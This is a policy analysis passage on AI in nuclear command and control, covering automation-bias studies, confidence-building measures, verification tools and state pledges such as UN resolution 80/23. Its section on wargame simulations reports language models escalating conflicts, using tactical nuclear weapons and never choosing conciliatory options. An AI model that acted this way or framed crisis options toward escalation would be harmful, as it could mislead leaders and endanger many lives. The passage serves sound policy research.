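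A statement that the adviser had undergone extensive testing did influence the cadets. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read this, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. IST's players also made testing a top priority. The researchers had randomised whether the cadets received correct advice, so a claim of thorough testing can evidently raise trust even when it has no bearing on accuracy. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

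The best support for how IST's players treated machine advice comes from a study with higher stakes. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion, but that is an improvement only if people become better at telling good advice from bad. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI.

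Distrust and over-reliance can also occur in the same person. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A warning officer could likewise doubt the software and still search less carefully because it was running.

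Both errors have occurred outside the laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses cases from driving, aviation and air defence to show how over-reliance leads knowledgeable users into obvious mistakes. The opposite error occurred in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

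The two errors probably affect different people in NC3. A leader may see a nuclear warning once in a lifetime, much like IST's players with their unfamiliar tools, and may be inclined to doubt it. An operator sees the system's output every day. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Years of correct outputs could therefore make operators less alert. If an operator accepts a false assessment and an officer briefs it to the president, the president hears it as human advice, so distrusting machines would not help the president catch the error.

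### Language models that recommend escalation

A crisis could also escalate if an adviser asked a language model for options, the model recommended escalation, and a leader acted on the result. The 2023 report did not examine this pathway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that some respondents to IST's 2026 survey thought older software that is traceable and rule-based might earn trust, but several ruled out trusting generative AI because operators could not check its output in time.

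Evidence that AI models escalate conflicts in simulations has grown since 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models acted as national decision-makers. All five escalated, although peaceful actions were more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulated US–China conflict by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

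According to *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games in Payne's nuclear simulation, but in every game with a deadline. The models could choose from eight conciliatory options, from a minor concession to surrender, and never chose any. They reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those cases the simulation's random-accident rule had turned a lesser choice into a full strategic strike.

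Researchers disagree about how much such games reveal. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and victory conditions taken from game theory. His deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of the story. The limits of such games are clearer in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which gave nine models a single decision. In its scenario, only one side has nuclear weapons, retaliation is impossible, and launching always wins, so a model that launches may simply be playing the game well.

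Small changes in the instructions can also alter the outcome. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that changing only the format of the character description shifted cooperation by about 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 but about one point in DeepSeek-V3.2. These simulations were not about nuclear crises, but the finding makes any single escalation rate hard to interpret.

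Comparisons within a study seem more reliable than the absolute rates it reports. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models differed greatly in how often they went to war, but changes to the game pushed each of them in the same direction. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the scenario centred on coercion. The 95 percent rate of tactical nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore a poor forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis. The evidence that framing can make models more aggressive is stronger, and it matters because the staff who write the prompt in a crisis will frame the situation, perhaps without noticing.

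None of these simulations measured whether an official would follow the advice. Even if a human makes the final decision, the danger would remain, because a model can influence that decision by drafting the list of options. If it leaves out concessions, which the models in Payne's games never chose, a leader short of time may not consider any.

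## The proposed confidence-building measures and what states have done

Wehsener and colleagues propose confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI in NC3 because they doubt that states could agree on a full arms control regime. Arms control was already in decline when they wrote, with the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles having collapsed in 2019. The major powers were reluctant to limit a technology they were still developing. Governments were also less likely to negotiate because they couldn't yet tell how much AI would help or endanger them.

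No one had settled what a treaty should regulate, either. It could limit particular uses, such as automated launch, or it could limit the technology itself, using things inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres, as a proxy for AI capability.

The first of these reasons is stronger now because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in 2026 without a successor. The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because states sometimes find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state relied on them there. Deciding what to regulate is especially hard for NC3. The same image-recognition software can find trucks or missile launchers, so a limit on the technology would also restrict uses unrelated to nuclear weapons. If the limit covered only nuclear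 use, inspectors would have to examine some of a state's most secret systems.

### Four categories and twelve scales

The proposals fall into four categories: limits on use, standards for safety and responsible use, crisis communication, and education and collaboration. An appendix divides these into 12 scales, each running from a step one official or department could take to one that needs several governments.

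| Scale | Example at the low end | Example at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on use** | | |
| AI in NC3 and delivery systems | A US general rules out an AI "Dead Hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
| AI in contested areas | An official rules out AI decision support in a disputed territory | States limit some AI deployments during conflict |
| **Safety and responsible use** | | |
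| Testing and assurance | An official promises internal standards for nuclear systems | States agree standards and allow inspections |
| Meaning of responsible use | The Pentagon's AI office explains its own view | States sign a set of principles |
| Human–AI interaction | An official promises a human in the loop for launch-related AI | States require one for certain NC3 systems |
| Security against data poisoning | A department promises to work with companies | States agree security standards |
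| **Crisis communication** | | |
| Channels | An ambassador messages a counterpart on WhatsApp | The US president calls Russia and China on a shared hotline |
| Emergency teams for AI incidents | One agency creates a team | Several states let their teams work together |
| Attribution of attacks on AI | An official blames an adversary | An international body investigates |
| **Education and collaboration** | | |
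| Private-sector contacts | Researchers from allied countries talk informally | The UN creates a working group for companies |
| Education for decision makers | A department briefs its staff | Officials and researchers from several states meet regularly |
| Doctrine | An official defines strategic stability in public | States exchange shared definitions |

The list is a useful set of options but gives little help in deciding what to do first. Most scales repeat the same middle options, from national declarations to UN working groups, without explaining which would work best for that subject. The scales are also built as if measures that take more effort always need more international collaboration, which is often untrue. For example, in September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to carry out a "fail-safe review" that takes account of AI. In such a review,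 a state searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail, which takes great effort but needs no foreign partner.

Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile with the report's own warnings. A WhatsApp message is quick, but an ambassador who follows the report's advice to assume a breach would have to wonder who sent it.

### From an official's promise to an agreement

The first step on the scale for human–AI interaction is an official's statement that all AI systems related to nuclear launch will have a human in the loop. The statement signals the current leadership's intentions to other governments and to the official's own staff. It takes almost no effort to make and may not last beyond the next change of personnel. Outsiders can verify that the official said it and watch for colleagues who contradict it.

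A national declaration commits the whole government. Ministries can turn it into military orders and contract requirements, and legislators or auditors with security clearances can check whether new systems comply. A foreign rival can't see any of that, but it can read the published policy and would notice if the next edition dropped the commitment.

A bilateral commitment gives each government standing to question the other and to complain. The two governments have to agree on the wording, which may expose disagreements about what "control" means. They still can't inspect each other's software. They could invite observers to an exercise in which officers authenticate a launch order by hand, but this would prove only that a manual procedure exists, without ruling out an automatic one.

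A multilateral agreement could bring in the states with the smallest arsenals and the shortest warning times. The report's example would require a human in the loop for "certain NC3 systems", which is narrower than the official's promise about all launch-related systems. That narrower scope is realistic, since each new signatory may want its own exception. Verification would probably require letting foreign inspectors into command posts. Even an honest inspection could soon be out of date, because a software update can turn a system that recommends an action into one that carries it out.

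### Tools for checking AI systems

Participants in the IST project proposed several tools to support such agreements, including shared standards for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Common tests would let states describe the reliability of their systems in the same terms. They might also make an adversary's systems safer, which benefits everyone if those systems warn of nuclear attack.

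The players also worried that a state sharing too much about its test methods might help an adversary build better weapons or reveal which attacks it has failed to test for. Technical participants answered that states could standardise testing openly without giving away sensitive methods. For instance, they could agree to test every warning system against forged data and broken sensors while keeping the forgeries secret. The case for sharing is much stronger for early warning than for targeting, because more reliable targeting software also makes a rival's weapons more effective.

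Red teams, groups of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would look for what the standard tests miss. Wehsener and colleagues think there are too few AI red teams and suggest that these teams pool their findings, as cybersecurity teams already do through information-sharing centres. One technical participant argued that "we will not be able to certify our way to AI Safety". A system may still have flaws even when a red team finds none.

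Zero-knowledge proofs, a more ambitious measure, are cryptographic methods that let one party prove to another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A state could publish a digital fingerprint of its warning model, which would commit it to that exact model, and agree on a set of test cases with a rival. It would then run the model on them and supply a proof that the fingerprinted model had produced the answers. The rival would learn the model's score but not how the model works. A 2021 paper by Liu, Xie and Zhang, cited in the IST report, describes such proofs for a type of neural network common in image recognition.

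This would solve only part of the problem. The proof concerns a calculation, so it can't show that the command post is using the same model, that no second system is running alongside it, or that an officer reads the output before acting. A rival that helped choose the test cases would also learn from the results which kinds of deception the model fails to catch.

Compute tracking would monitor the processors that run AI by licensing computing firms and checking where chips go. Wehsener and colleagues call compute probably the most viable AI-related technology to verify. That may be true for the training of very large models, but compute tracking is poorly suited to NC3. A program that classifies radar tracks can be small, and a military could run it on a few of the thousands of chips it owns for other purposes.

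They are also sceptical of proposals for an "IAEA for compute", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The five nuclear-armed states that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept IAEA inspections only under voluntary arrangements, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the treaty. The agency's model is therefore weakest in the nine countries that have nuclear command systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents to the nuclear section of IST's 2026 survey agreed that robust ways of verifying AI in NC3 did not yet exist.

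### What states have promised

Governments have made the most progress on human control of launch, though there is no evidence that the IST report caused this. In 2022, before the report appeared, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep humans involved in actions critical to nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This political statement put the United States and China on the bilateral step of the scale, but it included no way to verify compliance.

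In the US Congress, a 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The ban would have given auditors something definite to enforce, but the bill did not become law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 instead contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action to carry it out.

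On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the widest statement, resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in NC3, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico had introduced the draft in October. In the resolution, which is not legally binding, member states demand human control and oversight of NC3 systems. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself, and to explain how they put those policies into practice.

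No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond NC3 and to recognise that nuclear-armed states manage and disclose their systems differently.

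The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China gave similar reasons. This is a fair description of the text, which mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. It does not mention the possibility that AI could catch a false alarm or keep communications working under attack.

American diplomats also objected more broadly to UN involvement. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI in general, they said that their government would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They warned of a global governance regime with centralised control over the technology and over American forces, and called a UN attempt to determine the future of AI a gross violation of sovereignty, though they welcomed talks on military AI outside the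 UN. This statement is not direct evidence of why they opposed the nuclear resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the two "no" votes consistent with each other, and notes that the United States had supported a similar general resolution a year earlier.

The wording of these promises matters more than their number. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Anglo-French policy quoted in the resolution covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which includes at least some warning and advice. The resolution itself covers command, control and communications systems as a whole. A government could sincerely support the Biden-Xi wording but reject the resolution's, because it might give other states grounds to question almost any software in that government's nuclear forces.

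The resolution also placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026, so its sponsors do not have to argue again about whether the Assembly should discuss AI in NC3. A new vote would be most informative if one of the nuclear-armed states changed its position, since another large majority without them would add little.

### The 2026 NPT conference and crisis communication

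The NPT's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference president announced on 22 May that the members could not reach consensus on an eight-page draft. Iran and the United States were among the states in dispute. The last draft still referred to strategic risk reduction and verification, according to the United Nations, but earlier versions had stronger language on disarmament.

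Crisis communication attracted wider support than the rest of the agenda. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) describes a joint statement, organised by Switzerland, in which 50 countries credited crisis channels, notifications and talks on doctrine with helping to prevent nuclear conflict. A group including the United States and Britain called for communication lines that would survive a crisis. IST concludes that the conference "showed that consensus is still possible", even though the conference failed to reach one. IST is promoting a crisis channel of its own, so it has a stake in the subject.

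That project, CATALINK, is a blueprint for a channel that would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Existing hotlines mostly link two countries, so they are poorly suited to a crisis involving three. CATALINK would use open-source technology, so each government could check the design for backdoors instead of trusting a rival's equipment. States could adopt it without agreeing on a definition of AI or opening their NC3 to inspection. A leader who doubted a warning of attack could ask the supposed attacker about it, although the answer might be a lie and a few minutes might not be enough to judge it.

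Governments need somewhere to negotiate even this modest measure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the "P5 process", a forum of the five nuclear-armed NPT members, a crucial route to CBMs on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication, but says its dialogue has stalled in recent years. Russia's demand that nuclear-armed states talk among themselves first would therefore send the issue to a forum that has produced little and that excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

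### Are launch pledges worth having?

Critics of "human in the loop" pledges argue, with good reason, that nobody can verify them and that most concern the last step of a process that AI may already have shaped. A president who orders a launch because two alarms seem to confirm each other, when both came from one corrupted data stream, has still kept the promise that Biden and Xi made. Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner make a related point in the foreword to IST's 2026 survey, where they write that policy has kept AI away from launch decisions while AI has been moving into sensing, warning and decision support. Shanahan is the retired general whose rejection of an AI "Dead Hand" is the 2023 report's example of a low-effort measure.

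Supporters reply that a public promise sets an expectation by which others can judge later conduct, and gives governments a reason to talk. RSIS makes this case for resolution 80/23, but acknowledges that states have not yet defined human control or decided what counts as oversight. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is less enthusiastic, describing the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

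The reply is convincing for launch itself, but how convincing depends on which state makes the promise. The United States and China had little desire to automate the decision, so they gave up little by promising not to. Some respondents to the IST survey worried more about a weaker state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike and builds an AI-enabled system to retaliate automatically. A pledge from such a state would matter more but be harder to get. Pakistan abstained on the resolution and North Korea opposed it.

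The critics are right that a promise about launch is not enough to address AI used for warning and advice. The report's scales contain better starting points, though the report does little to single them out. One is a rule that a person must brief leaders on certain AI outputs, which would help only if that person could see the underlying data. Another is a norm against poisoning safety-critical data streams. Each state would benefit if its rivals' warning systems stayed accurate. But the satellites that supply warning data often serve conventional forces too, so a military may want to interfere with them in a war. A victim might also need weeks to establish who had tampered with its data.

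IST surveyed specialists in the United States on how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, and respondents could choose several answers. Seventy-two percent supported AI-specific confidence-building measures, 62 percent supported red lines or bans on specific uses, and 59 percent supported using AI to improve treaty verification. Only 26 percent supported relying on informal norms alone. The percentages fit a total of 39 respondents, so the 72 percent represents about 28 people.

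Of the full panel of 111, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent were opposed. Some of the others doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements, or thought that non-binding norms should come first. But when asked about ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in general, respondents rated international coordination the least effective, well behind testing and technical safeguards. Forty-four percent expressed confidence in it.
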